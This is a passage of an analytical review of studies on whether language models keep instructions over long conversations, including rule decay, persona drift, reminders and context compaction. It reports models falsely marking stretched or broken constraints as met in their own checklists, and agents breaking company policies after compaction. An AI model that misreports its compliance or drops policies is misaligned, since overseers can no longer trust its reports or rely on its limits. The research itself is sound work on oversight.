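- format, such as a numbered list of exactly three items
- persona, such as a formal Victorian correspondent who avoids contractions
- factual, such as a stated preference to remember
- logical, such as never recommending a product that costs more than $50

The user then asks related questions that never repeat the rule but encourage the model to break it. For example, after setting a rule to use exactly three bullet points, the user asks for the pros and cons of several approaches. Zhu and Yuan tested seven models at turns 3, 5, 7, 10 and 12, with 25 replies per model for each type of rule, or 875 replies in all. GPT-5.4 judged whether each reply completed the task and obeyed the rule. The retention score is the share of replies that did both.

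To test recall separately from obedience, the experimenters split the conversation into two copies. One copy gets the next task, and the other gets a request to list the model's active instructions. Neither copy contains the other's reply, so the recall request can't remind the model of the rule during the task, whereas the recall questions in *Style Amnesia* did.

Let r be 1 if the model restates the rule and 0 if it doesn't, and let b be 1 if the model obeys the rule in the other copy and 0 if it doesn't. The rate of rules recalled but broken is

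SIC⁺ = (number of tests where r = 1 and b = 0) / (number of tests)

SIC stands for "state integrity collapse". A companion score, SIC⁻, counts rules that the model obeys but can't restate. Subtracting average obedience from average recall would hide both kinds of mismatch. A model that restates 80% of its rules and obeys 80% would show no gap, even if it broke 20% that it could restate and obeyed another 20% that it couldn't.

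Zhu and Yuan write that the user states the rule, but in their appendix's prompt it is in the system message. StateTrack-Bench therefore can't show whether users' or operators' rules decay faster, though it can still be used to compare types of rule.

### Little change over twelve turns

Average retention was 90.9% at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12, and it stayed within a point of that range in between. Gemini-3.1-Pro produced 47 of the 79 failures. The other six models averaged 95.3% at turn 3 and 96.0% at turn 12, so their average showed no decay.

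Gemini's retention was 64% at turn 3, rose to 68% at turn 10, and later fell to 54%. With 25 replies per turn, the standard error of a 10-point drop is about 14 points. Some of Gemini's scores, including the 54%, are also puzzling because a score based on 25 replies must be a multiple of 4%. Most of its failures weren't decay, since it already failed 36% of the time at turn 3.

The conversations may have been too short for decay to appear. By turn 12, requests and replies totalled about 1,800 tokens in the four models for which Zhu and Yuan give token counts. SEQUOR's conversations averaged about 600 tokens per turn, so they reached that length by turn 3.

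A pilot with 40 longer conversations did find a decline. Between turns 20 and 50, retention fell from 92.5% to 82.5% in GPT-5.4, from 47.5% to 32.5% in Gemini, and from 100% to 95% in DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The drops equal four, six and two replies. Some of the added failures may also be unrelated to the rule, because the benchmark's later questions are more complex and a reply that obeys the rule but fails the task still counts as a failure.

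### Recalled but broken

When Zhu and Yuan ran the recall probe on the 79 failures, the model restated the rule in 70 of them (88.6%), which gives an SIC⁺ of 8.0% (70 of 875). Without Gemini, the rule was restated in 27 of 32 failures (84.4%), and SIC⁺ was 3.6%. If these figures are right, better memory would not have prevented most of the failures.

A smaller check of 70 replies casts doubt on the 88.6% figure. With the task and the rule scored separately, 57 replies followed the rule, but only 40 of those also completed the task. So 17 of the 30 failed replies didn't break the rule. If the main test also counted such replies as failures, some of the rules it classed as "recalled but broken" weren't broken.

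The models also restated only 3 of the 13 rules they broke in this check. Gemini restated none of its ten rules, although it had restated the rule in 43 of its 47 failures in the main test. In some cases, the models may have refused to restate the rule. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, once ended its reply with a word count in brackets, as the rule required, but refused to state the rule in the other copy. A request to list all active instructions resembles an attempt to extract a confidential system prompt, which models often resist.

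Another gap is that the main test ran the probe only on failures, which is enough to calculate SIC⁺ but not to show whether forgetting makes failure more likely. For example, if models could restate the rule after 99% of their successes, failed recall would be about eleven times as common after failures as after successes (11.4% against 1%).

*Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) provides the better evidence that models break rules they can recall. The earlier comparison between Gemini Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4 also comes from this paper. Seven models developed research proposals from a brief with five to eight firm constraints, while the user pressed for more novelty and more components. After each of the first five turns in every multi-turn conversation, not just the failures, Kruthof asked the model to restate the constraints in a separate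 branch of the conversation. In the last of these checks, every answer that wasn't cut off by a length limit was accurate enough to pass.

Even so, the share of pressured conversations whose final proposal stretched or broke a constraint ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama 3.3 70B. These rates depend heavily on which model is the judge. Those figures are from Claude Opus 4.6, which rated about nine in ten of the failures as stretching a constraint without clearly breaking it. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the range was 42.1% to 98.7%.

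In their final checklists, five of the models listed 229 constraints that the judge considered stretched or broken. They marked 223 of these as met and flagged none as a problem. A user who asks a model whether it is still following a rule may therefore get an accurate statement of the rule but a wrong answer about compliance.

### Counting at turn 50

In another long test without Gemini, Zhu and Yuan gave six models twelve rules (four numerical, four format and four logical) and tested them at turns 12, 30 and 50. A program checked only whether each reply obeyed the rule, not whether it completed the task. Together, the models passed 68 of 72 checks at turn 12, 69 at turn 30 and 65 at turn 50. GPT-5.4 scored 91.7% at both turn 12 and turn 50, although its score had declined in the pilot.

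At turn 50, the models recalled the numerical rules every time but obeyed them in only 19 of 24 replies (79.2%). All five failures involved counting something within the reply.

Zhu and Yuan don't give a separate score for numerical rules at turn 12, but the totals limit what it could be. The models broke four rules at that turn, counting all types. If all four were numerical, compliance with numerical rules was already 83.3% and later fell by just one reply. If none were, compliance was 100% and later fell by 21 points. The data therefore fit either numerical rules being hard to follow at any turn or substantial decay.

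Exact word counts are hard for models even in a single turn. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models for single-turn answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words, and only 49.5% of the answers had the right length. When the instruction was to "avoid using any number of words other than" the target, 28.9% did.

Numerical rules vary widely in difficulty. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested fifteen models on one rule at a time in a single turn. The models wrote the required number of sentences essentially every time, but wrote a sentence that correctly stated its own word count only 22% of the time. A benchmark can therefore make numerical rules look robust or fragile depending on what it asks models to count.

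Knowing how each reply failed would help separate difficulty from decay. If a model must end every reply with its word count and gives 52 instead of 54, it is still applying the rule. If it leaves the count out, poor arithmetic can't be the reason. Zhu and Yuan describe a case from the 70-reply check in which GPT-5.4-mini left out the count but restated the rule in the other copy. They don't give a similar breakdown of the five failures at turn 50. Testing the same rules at turn 1 would also help by giving a starting rate for each.

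### Two rankings of the same five types

Zhu and Yuan publish two sets of averages for the five types, one in the text and one in a table that breaks the scores down by model, and the two sets disagree. The last column below comes from their check of 70 replies, which covered only 14 per type and scored only the rule.

| Type | Average in the text | Implied failures out of 175 | Average in the table by model | Rule obeyed in the small check |
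|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 93.7% | 11 | 95.4% | 92.9% |
| Numerical | 91.4% | 15 | 87.7% | 71.4% |
| Format | 91.4% | 15 | 85.5% | 78.6% |
| Persona | 89.7% | 18 | 95.2% | 71.4% |
| Logical | 88.6% | 20 | 83.5% | 92.9% |

Persona differs most between the text and the table, ranking second-lowest in the text but almost tied for first in the table. The averages in the text are more credible because they correspond to 79 failures, which matches the total reported elsewhere, while those in the table correspond to about 92.

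GPT-5.4-mini's reported scores are inconsistent. Its overall retention was 98.4%, or two failures in 125 replies, but its 84% on format rules in the table would mean four failures in 25 replies on that type alone. Its five scores in the table average only 89%. Many of the table's scores, such as 90.4%, are also impossible with 25 replies. All the table's scores are multiples of 0.8%, as they would be if each were based on 125 replies, so the table may come from a larger run that the paper doesn't describe.

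The two sets of figures differ in how strongly they support one of the paper's main claims, that "symbolic" rules (numerical, format and logical) are more fragile than "semantic" ones (factual and persona). Semantic rules lead by about 10 points in the table, but by about one point in the averages that match the failure count.

Factual rules come first in both rankings and tie for first in the small check, so that result has the most support. But in the text's figures they are only nine failures ahead of logical rules, which is less than two standard errors if every reply is treated as independent. Gemini produced most of the failures, so the ranking largely describes one model.

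Logical rules come last in both rankings but tie for first in the small check. The judge may have scored them too low. When human graders rescored 120 replies, they disagreed with the judge on about five persona replies and three logical ones, and the judge was stricter in both groups. Strict grading could therefore partly explain why persona and logical rules are the two lowest types in the text's ranking.

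The categories also overlap. A list of exactly three items is a format rule that requires counting, and a $50 price limit is a logical rule that depends on a number. It may be more useful to distinguish rules the model must track throughout the reply, such as a limit on the length of every word, from rules it can satisfy once, such as including a required word. In Vasileva's single-turn tests, compliance with the first kind fell faster as the number of rules grew.

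None of these rankings shows which type decays fastest, because both of StateTrack-Bench's sets of averages combine all five turns, and SysBench's scores by type also combine turns. Kruthof came closer to measuring change by comparing types with and without pressure from the user. Models stretched or broke 2.5% of prohibitions and 19.8% of resource limits, the lowest and highest rates of any type, but Kruthof detected no difference between types in the effect of pressure.

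### How personas fade

A pass-or-fail score over twelve turns can miss a slowly fading persona, because a character can lose much of its manner before a judge fails it. Longer tests with graded scores show personas drifting towards the model's default behaviour. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) tracked sarcastic and cold personas over 100 turns in three models. The sarcastic personas became less hostile, especially in the DeepSeek and GPT models, while Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most stable. The cold personas became warmer and more humanlike in all three.

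The fictional characters tested by Luz de Araujo and colleagues faded in the same direction, and so did their answers to a personality questionnaire. Models playing a character at first answered more harmful requests than the control runs did, then refused more of them as the character faded. An operator can therefore get safer replies as the persona fades, but loses the character.

Personas close to the model's default are therefore easier to keep, like the happy voices in *Style Amnesia*. A "friendly, helpful assistant" might pass at turn 100 even if the instruction had stopped working, but a sarcastic Victorian would not. Each persona therefore needs its own control run.

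A model's default persona can drift too. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked this drift in three open-weight models by measuring how far their internal activations moved along a direction that separates the usual assistant from other roles. The models drifted most often in conversations about therapy and philosophy, and generally stayed stable in coding conversations.

*ContextEcho* (2026), however, reports drift in long coding sessions across 23 models from ten organisations. Some drifted almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because the *ContextEcho* experiments gave each model a session recorded with a different model, and part of the drift may be imitation of that model's style. Inserting an exchange of about 78 tokens before the test question moved all 23 models back towards their usual manner.

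Operators probably write most personas. If personas fade faster than formatting rules, system-prompt constraints will seem to decay faster than user-stated ones, even if it makes no difference which message a constraint appears in.

### Repeating the rule and updating the list

Zhu and Yuan reminded models of the rule after they failed. The models fully recovered in 49 of the 79 cases, including 25 of Gemini's 47. No comparison group got a second attempt without a reminder, so some of these recoveries might have happened anyway.

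In Structured State Anchoring, the paper's main remedy, software puts a block listing the active rules before every turn, rewrites each rule as a condition it can check, and checks the reply, allowing up to two retries. The table shows retention at turn 12 and the overhead of the full method.

| Model | No remedy | Reminder only | Full method | Extra tokens | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
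| GPT-5.4 | 96.0% | 97.6% | 99.2% | 18% | 34% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 96.0% | 97.6% | 98.4% | 22% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.0% | 92.0% | 96.0% | 27% | 50% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 54.0% | 65.6% | 78.4% | 47% | 112% |

Repeating the rules accounts for 62% of the improvement and adds about 13% more tokens. Zhu and Yuan describe the 62% as a share of lost compliance, but that can't be right, because the shares for the three steps add up to 100% and Gemini still fails more than a fifth of the time. Checking and retrying accounts for another 24%. That step would raise scores at any turn, so its contribution isn't evidence that the method prevents decay.

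Reminders help some models more than others. When Kruthof had models review the brief after turns 2 and 4, the share of conversations with a stretched or broken constraint fell from 55.4% to 36.0% for Qwen3 235B but only from 93.4% to 92.1% for Llama 3.3 70B.

Anchoring can also make a model follow a rule that the user has cancelled. Zhu and Yuan tested this in 35 conversations where the user revoked or changed a rule. Given only the conversation, the models followed the old rule once. When the software kept inserting the outdated list, they followed it 26 times (74.3%). With an updated list, they never followed the old rule and replied correctly 97.1% of the time. The outdated list probably caused most of these errors, since it presented the cancelled rule as active. The remedy therefore depends on software that detects when a user revokes or changes a rule.

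Asking the model to keep its own list of rules may not solve this. Varshney and Yadav had an untrained Llama 3.1 8B write out its current and cancelled rules before each reply. The list was correct 0.3% of the time, and compliance with the rules in force fell from 79.3% to 58.7%.

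## Prohibitions and requirements compared in one long task

Operators state many of their most important rules as prohibitions, such as never revealing a password. If prohibitions fail sooner than requirements, they could, like fast-fading personas, make system prompts look less durable than users' rules. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) argues that prohibitions fade sooner, based on a long task in which twelve models had to follow both kinds of rule at once. The full results support a narrower conclusion. Three of the four models with detailed data often broke a ban on bullet points, and two of them clearly broke it more as the conversation grew.

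### A debugging session with eight rules

The model plays an assistant helping software engineers investigate a failed cache connection. Its tools for reading files and running commands return prepared results. At turn 2, it reads a file called security_policy.txt, which contains three requirements and five prohibitions for the session. The investigation continues until turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, when the user asks for a detailed technical summary of the incident. A program checks that summary against each rule by searching the text.

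The experiment has three arms and 4,416 runs, with about 30 runs for each model at each depth in each arm. The plain arm adds nothing to the conversation. The second arm adds descriptions of twenty cloud-computing tools, averaging 482 tokens each, or about 9,600 in total. The third arm, which covers only two models, adds neutral text.

The rules in this test arrive in a file as tool output, so they are neither system-level nor user-stated. Gamage writes about system-prompt policies, but the system prompt here contains only the model's role and task. Tool output ranks below both operators and users in an instruction hierarchy. According to the file, no later user instruction may override the rules, but a model trained to distrust commands in tool output may ignore that. Some failures may therefore reflect the file's low authority. Testing how long such rules last in a system prompt would require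 moving them there and rerunning the script.

The table shows compliance in the plain arm at turns 5 and 25, for the four models whose results include each rule separately.

| Rule | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen 3.5 | Nemotron 120B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 57% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Include the incident number | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 37% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
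| End with an "AUDIT-OK" tag | 100% → 100% | 47% → 33% | 43% → 87% | 100% → 100% |
| No bullet points | 73% → 20% | 60% → 10% | 77% → 63% | 100% → 100% |
| No code blocks | 100% → 53% | 100% → 93% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| No Markdown headings | 100% → 87% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| No first person | 100% → 97% | 100% → 93% | 100% → 97% | 100% → 100% |
| No use of "however" | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 97% | 100% → 100% |

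### One prohibition fell much further than the rest

Mistral's compliance with the bullet-point rule fell at each successive depth, from 73% at turn 5 to 53%, 37%, 33%, 27% and finally 20%. The model included an incident number every time, but the checker accepts any five digits after "INC-", so a wrong number would also pass.

The paper's abstract describes the first part of this fall, from 73% to 33% by turn 16, as a drop in "omission compliance", but the figures are for the bullet-point rule alone. Averaged over all five prohibitions, Mistral's compliance fell from 95% at turn 5 to 80% at turn 16 and 71% at turn 25. The ban on code blocks accounts for much of the remaining loss. Compliance with each of the other three prohibitions was still 87% or higher at the end.

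Compliance with requirements wasn't always stable either. Qwen ended its reply with the required tag less than half the time at every depth. Nemotron's compliance with the three requirements rose from 46% of checks at turn 5 to 96% at turn 25.

Gamage compared the two kinds of rule with a Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test, which compares failure rates within each combination of depth and arm and then pools the results. The test statistic was 147 for Mistral, 18.6 for Nemotron and 10.9 for Qwen, and the paper describes all three differences as being in the predicted direction. The compliance tables contradict this for two of the models. These are the average failure rates over all six depths and the first two arms:

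| Model | Requirements broken | Prohibitions broken |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 2% | 17% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 23% | 17% |
| Nemotron 120B | 17% | 11% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 0.1% |

The statistic has no sign, so it is large whichever kind of rule fails more often. Applying the same test to the published rates for all eight rules gives almost the same three values. The results for Qwen and Nemotron therefore appear significant in the opposite direction, with requirements failing more often than prohibitions.

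In a separate test, Gamage used a regression to check whether compliance with prohibitions decayed faster than compliance with requirements. In Mistral, each extra turn raised the odds of breaking a prohibition about 11% more than the odds of breaking a requirement (p = 0.04). The difference was also significant in Nemotron, but mostly because its compliance with requirements improved. With the added tool descriptions, Nemotron's average compliance with prohibitions was 88% at both turn 5 and turn 25. The regression couldn't give a reliable estimate for Qwen, whose compliance with the bullet-point rule was already 10% at turn 5 in that arm.

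The p-values also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Every run uses the same incident and prepared tool results, and the models run at temperature 0, which makes their output nearly deterministic. The thirty runs are therefore closer to repeats of one conversation than to thirty different conversations. The test treats the eight rules in one reply as independent observations, although they can fail together.

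Gemma broke no rules in 178 runs of the plain arm, and broke one in only two of 185 runs with added tool descriptions, by using bullet points. One explanation the paper suggests is that the service running Gemma may reinsert the system prompt before each reply. That wouldn't help Gemma follow these rules, because they aren't in the system prompt.

For the other eight models, the results show only the share of replies that broke at least one of the eight rules, not whether the broken rules were prohibitions or requirements. In the plain arm, that share rose from 23% at turn 5 to 70% at turn 25 for Claude 3 Haiku and from 3% to 47% for Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-4o mini broke at least one rule every time at every depth, so its failures aren't evidence of decay.

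### Why bullet points are a hard test

The final request is for a "clear and detailed technical summary" with a timeline, the failover sequence and the affected components. Models often present this kind of material as a bulleted list, so the request makes the rule against bulleted lists, one of the eight, especially hard to follow. It doesn't push the model towards the word "however", and it gives little reason to write in the first person.

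The experiment has no control run without the policy file, so it can't show how often the models would have followed each rule anyway. Incident reports may rarely contain "however", just as ordinary replies rarely contained the banned word in Varshney and Yadav's test. If so, near-perfect compliance with that ban is little evidence of obedience. But few reports would open with "STATUS:" by chance, so high scores on that requirement are much stronger evidence. A fairer set of prohibitions would ban things the model normally does. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) does this in a single-turn test with 2,500 prompts, each banning the word the model would most naturally answer with.

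The request is the same at every depth, so its wording alone can't explain the decline. But it calls for specific details from the logs and configuration files the model has read, and a longer investigation may give the model more of these to report. A longer report has more places for a bullet point or a block of code, the two things Mistral increasingly used. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of starting any given line with a bullet. A 20-line report would have no bullets 67% of the time (0.98²⁰), but an 80-line report only 20% of the time (0.98⁸⁰). Compliance would fall by 47 points even though the chance per line stayed the same. But a single incident number meets the requirement to include one, however long the report is. Gamage acknowledges that reply lengths vary and that the scores don't correct for the number of chances to break a rule.

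The paper tries to rule out difficulty as an explanation by classing the incident number and the bullet-point ban as equally hard, so their different results should reflect the type of rule. Yet at turn 5, before much decay could occur, Mistral included the incident number 100% of the time but followed the bullet-point ban only 73% of the time. The pair classed as easy, the closing tag and the ban on "however", shows the reverse pattern. At turn 25 with the added tool descriptions, Qwen followed the requirement 37% of the time and the prohibition 90%, while Nemotron followed them 67% and 100% of the time.

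### Prohibitions in other tests

Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, found that prohibitions held up better than some requirements when models were given a second task. In this single-turn test, three models had to follow a formatting rule while writing a text, first alone and then with an extra problem to solve. With one arithmetic problem added, compliance with a required closing phrase fell by 50 points in DeepSeek-V3.1 and by 17 in both o4-mini and Llama 3.3 70B. Compliance with bans on particular words did not fall in any of the three, and compliance with a ban on commas fell only in DeepSeek, by 11 points. Each type of rule had just six test items, so the exact sizes of these drops are uncertain.

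The closing phrase resembles the "AUDIT-OK" tag, the requirement that Qwen most often missed. Where a rule applies in the reply may therefore matter more than whether it requires or forbids something. A model can write "STATUS:" as soon as it begins, but it has to produce the tag after hundreds of tokens of other work.

Mittal and Gamage also draw opposite conclusions from a prohibition applying to every token. Mittal holds that each token is another opportunity to apply the rule, which keeps it active, while Gamage holds that the model has to suppress its normal behaviour again at each token. Neither measured this process directly.

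Vasileva tested fifteen models with sets of rules that no reply could fully satisfy, and all of them showed the same preferences. They followed a prohibition over a requirement in one type of conflict (91% against 0%), but in another they followed a requirement to include something concrete over a more abstract prohibition (73% against 0%). In Kruthof's multi-turn test, described earlier, models broke prohibitions less often than any other type of constraint.

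A preregistered attempt to replicate the original finding with DeepSeek V4 Pro got the opposite result. At turn 10, the model followed requirements in 0% of sessions and prohibitions in 39%. The model may never have adopted the requirement, so this doesn't establish that requirements decay faster, but it is evidence against the idea that they generally survive better.

### Attention dilution or earlier replies?

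Gamage considers attention dilution the main cause of the decline. But all eight rules are in the same short file, so dilution applies equally to all of them. It can explain why only some rules fail only if those rules depend more on continued attention. A strong habit of using bullet points could have that effect, but then the explanation depends on the habit as much as on the type of rule.

The added tool descriptions are a more direct test of dilution, and their results are mixed. Mistral's average compliance with the bullet-point rule across the six depths was 40.5% in the plain arm and 39.3% with about 9,600 extra tokens. Qwen's average fell from 31% to 8% with the added text, and most of that gap was already present at turn 5. If the amount of text alone caused the failures, the extra tokens would probably have affected Mistral too.

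The arm with neutral padding also suggests that text length alone doesn't explain the increase in failures. In Llama, the padding caused none of the increase that the tool descriptions caused, and in Gemini 2.5 Flash it caused 38%. The paper attributes the remaining 62% to 100% to the descriptions' content. The padding was also longer than the descriptions, at 620 tokens per item against 482, which would normally make it more disruptive. But the tool descriptions raised the average share of replies with a broken rule by only about 13 percentage points in Gemini and 7 in Llama. With about 180 runs in each arm, the standard errors are about 5 and 4 points, so the split between length and content is very uncertain, especially for Llama.

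In another analysis, the number of tokens predicted failure (p = 3.4 × 10⁻⁸), while the number of turns added no detectable information (p = 0.78). Token count can predict failure without causing it, so this need not conflict with the padding result. Longer transcripts also contain more tool results, more earlier replies and more material for the final report. If the analysis combined runs with and without tool descriptions, the effect of those descriptions could also have appeared as an effect of token count.

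Another explanation is in-context reinforcement. Earlier replies that include the incident number would help sustain that requirement, while earlier replies with bullet points would weaken the ban on them, even if attention to the policy file stayed the same.

Gamage argues that reinforcement can't be the whole explanation, because requirements would then have been uniformly reliable from turn 5. That doesn't follow, because reinforcement strengthens whatever pattern is already present, so it should be weak early on and grow. Nemotron's rise from 46% to 96% on requirements fits reinforcement better than dilution. A model that leaves out the closing tag in its first few replies may also learn from them to keep leaving it out, which could explain why Qwen never recovered.

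Obeying these prohibitions can leave visible examples, although the paper also describes an obeyed prohibition as leaving none. The policy told the model to use numbered lists instead of bullet points and "this agent" instead of "I", and later replies can copy both replacements. Yet the first-person ban held at 90% or above in all four models, while the bullet-point ban often failed, so having a replacement doesn't explain the difference.

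The paper's full text leaves open whether reinforcement independently keeps models following requirements. The later abstract on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, states more confidently that outputs which obey a requirement "self-reinforce forward". The experiment can't confirm this, because each model always saw its own earlier replies.

### The experiment with a clean history

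An experimenter could separate the two causes by keeping the transcript long but changing the model's earlier replies. Gamage proposes one version of this for future work, a late test with perfectly compliant earlier replies. A fuller design would take the conversation up to turn 25 and give the same final request after four versions of it:

- the model's own replies, unchanged
- the same replies edited to obey all eight rules
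- the same replies edited to obey the prohibitions but leave out the three required items
- neutral replies of the same length that neither follow nor break the formatting rules

If Mistral's compliance with the bullet-point rule returned to about 73% with the edited replies, its earlier breaches would probably explain most of the decline. If compliance stayed near 20%, the cause would have to be the conversation's length, its other content or the larger amount of material to summarise. To rule out the last of these, the experimenter could have the model read every log by turn 5 and fill the remaining turns with questions about them. The third version tests the requirements. If the model stopped giving the incident number when its earlier replies lacked it, the number's presence in those replies had been keeping the model compliant. The neutral version is needed because perfect replies add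 new examples to copy as well as removing bad ones.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, ran a similar experiment with arithmetic. They gave the model a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. On every turn, the user named a word and the model added its number to a running total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with answers that contained a chosen share of errors, then checked whether the model added the next number correctly to the previous total, whether or not that total was right.

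With no errors in the history, smaller models still became less accurate by turn 100, so length alone reduced their accuracy. The larger Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 235B remained almost perfect, but their accuracy also fell when the history contained more errors. Qwen3 models that reason before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their written reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. If formatting rules work the same way, earlier breaches may matter much less in reasoning models.

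*Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (Ghazanfari, Casanova et al., 2026) used a task closer to instruction following. Nine models played the controller in a 36-turn exchange with a pilot over San Francisco Bay, under five system prompts with increasingly detailed rules. The conversation history contained either the model's own earlier replies or the human controller's actual replies. With the models' own replies, the most detailed prompt did badly because errors accumulated. Using the human controller's replies fixed this. In one example, a model that had fallen into a loop of acknowledgements answered only "Roger" when it should have ended radar service and handed the aircraft to another controller. With the human controller's replies in its history, it gave the handoff and the right frequency.

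The controller's replies also contain correct phrasing and information about the flight, so the improvement doesn't come only from removing errors. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) avoids adding such help by replacing every assistant reply before the last with the word "Acknowledged" while keeping all the user's messages. It also includes a control for the shorter history. This design would suit the debugging task if the tool results stayed in place. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports that removing the model's replies can partly restore performance in multi-turn maths, which is further evidence that a model's earlier answers can do harm.

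### What the safe turn depth measures

Gamage converts the decline into a "safe turn depth", the point at which compliance with the bullet-point rule falls to 50%. The calculation draws a straight line between the depths on either side of that point. Mistral scored 53.3% at turn 10 and 36.7% at turn 13, so its safe turn depth is

10 + 3 × (53.3 − 50) / (53.3 − 36.7) = 10.6 turns

The 95% interval runs from 5.0 to 16.7 turns. Mistral's scores at turns 10 and 13 were the same in both arms, so the choice of arm doesn't affect this calculation. With the added tool descriptions, however, its compliance was already 50% at turn 5 and rose slightly at turn 10.

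The paper defines the measure using the arm with added tool descriptions, but Qwen's published value of 7.1 turns can't come from there. In that arm, Qwen's compliance was 10% at turn 5 and never rose above 13%. The plain arm gives the published value:

5 + 5 × (60 − 50) / (60 − 36.7) = 7.1 turns

By the paper's definition, Qwen's limit would therefore be before turn 5, the shallowest depth tested. Nemotron's entry is more misleading. The paper lists its safe turn depth as more than 25 because its scores didn't cross 50% in a steady decline, but in the arm that defines the measure, they never reached 50%, ranging from 23% to 43%.

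Even a correctly calculated value isn't safe in the usual sense, because the model breaks the rule half the time at that point. Mistral already broke it in more than a quarter of replies at turn 5. An operator who needed 95% compliance would need a separate limit for each rule, set below anything this experiment measured.

Gamage suggests converting the limit from turns to tokens because token count was the better predictor. For Mistral, 10.6 turns correspond to about 15,000 tokens. A token budget would account for long messages, but the padding results suggest that 15,000 tokens of one kind of text may not have the same effect as 15,000 of another.

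### Restating the rules

The main practical advice is to restate prohibitions before the safe turn depth, which means every ten turns or fewer for Mistral and every seven or fewer for Qwen. According to the original abstract, this "restores compliance without retraining", and the ICML abstract also presents it as a finding. But none of the three arms includes restated rules, and the full text reports no other test of restating them, so the benefit has not been measured in this task.

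Repeating the rules may still work, since it helped in several of the experiments described earlier. Mittal found that compliance with a single rule was between 90% and 100% when the prompt labelled the rule as important and ended with a reminder. That prompt also dropped the original writing task, so the high compliance can't be attributed to the reminder alone. When prompts contained up to five rules, a general reminder raised the share of replies that followed all of them by an average of only 2 to 6 points, depending on the model. Its effect ranged from a gain of 25 points to a loss of 20, with just ten prompts in each condition.

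The debugging task has eight rules, so a general reminder might have little effect. An experimenter could compare it with a reminder of only the bullet-point rule, worded either as "never use bullet points" or as "put every list in numbered form". If the second wording worked better, operators could protect some prohibitions by restating them as requirements.

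## What survives when old messages are summarised

Most of the experiments so far tested whether the model still obeyed a rule that stayed in the transcript. In a long agent session, the software may remove the rule. It usually keeps the operator's system prompt and removes the user's messages, so users' rules can disappear while operators' rules remain.

### How compaction works

Anthropic's *Compaction*, a guide to the feature in the company's API, lists four steps in replacing old messages with a summary:

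1. The API detects that the input has passed a set number of tokens.
2. The model writes a summary of the conversation.
3. The API stores the summary in a compaction block.
4. The model continues its reply from the summary.

On later requests, the API drops everything before the compaction block. According to AWS's *Compaction*, the trigger on its platform defaults to 150,000 tokens and can be set no lower than 50,000.

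Suppose a session reaches 150,000 tokens, including a 4,000-token system prompt and a 20-token rule in the user's third message. The model summarises the messages in 600 tokens. The next request includes the system prompt word for word, the summary, and perhaps the last few exchanges. It includes the user's rule only if the model restated it in the summary.

In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the system prompt survives summarisation unchanged because it isn't part of the message history, according to Anthropic's guide *Explore the context window*. Microsoft's agent framework also preserves system messages by default. An operator's prompt is usually short and fixed, so summarising it would save little space.

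Some harnesses protect part of the user's text too. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, has a summary method that keeps the input messages as well as the system messages. *RECAP* (2026), a method for training agents to work with compaction, keeps the original task prompt and the latest step. A rule in the user's opening request would survive in both, but a rule added at turn 3 would survive only if the summary included it.

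Claude Code also rereads the project's main instruction file, CLAUDE.md, from disk after compaction. A rule that a user writes there is almost as well protected as one that an operator puts in the system prompt, but the same rule typed into the chat survives only if the summary includes it. Rules that apply only to certain files or folders are lost at compaction and return when the agent next reads a matching file.

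Compaction may even strengthen the rules it leaves unchanged. In the example above, the system prompt's share of the context grows from under 3% to about 87%, and any old replies that broke its rules disappear. If dilution and in-context reinforcement cause decay, compaction should partly reverse it for the operator's rules while putting the user's rules at risk.

### One policy in four places

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested this difference directly by putting the same policy in four places and then compacting the history. In each session, the agent receives a policy, works through harmless tasks, and then gets a request that would break the policy if completed in the obvious way. For example, a policy might forbid email to addresses outside the company, and the final request might be to send a contract to an outside lawyer. A program checks the agent's tool call for the forbidden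 effect.

The test covered three models and five company policies. The table shows how much more often the agents broke the policy after compaction than with the full history.

| Where the policy was | Rise in violations |
|---|---|
| System message | 0 points |
| Standing user instruction | 50 points |
| Memory entry | 45 points |
| Tool output | 33 points |

Violations were 0% when the policy was in the system message because the harness left that message intact and the agent could still read the policy when the request arrived. They were also 0% when Chen's harness kept policies from outside the system message word for word. The system-message result therefore isn't evidence that models are more loyal to operators. To measure loyalty, an experimenter would have to preserve both the system and user messages or summarise both.

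The order of the other three is less certain. The percentages are consistent with 60 sessions per place, the number Chen used in another test with three models and five tasks. If so, the gap between user instructions and tool output would be about two standard errors. But there is no sign that the summaries favoured user instructions over tool output, as an instruction hierarchy would.

### When the summary leaves the rule out

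Chen's main test used seven models and nine policies, with each policy placed outside the protected system message. Each percentage for a single model comes from 27 sessions.

| Model | No policy | Policy in full history | After compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% |
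| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| All seven | 47% | 0% | 30% |

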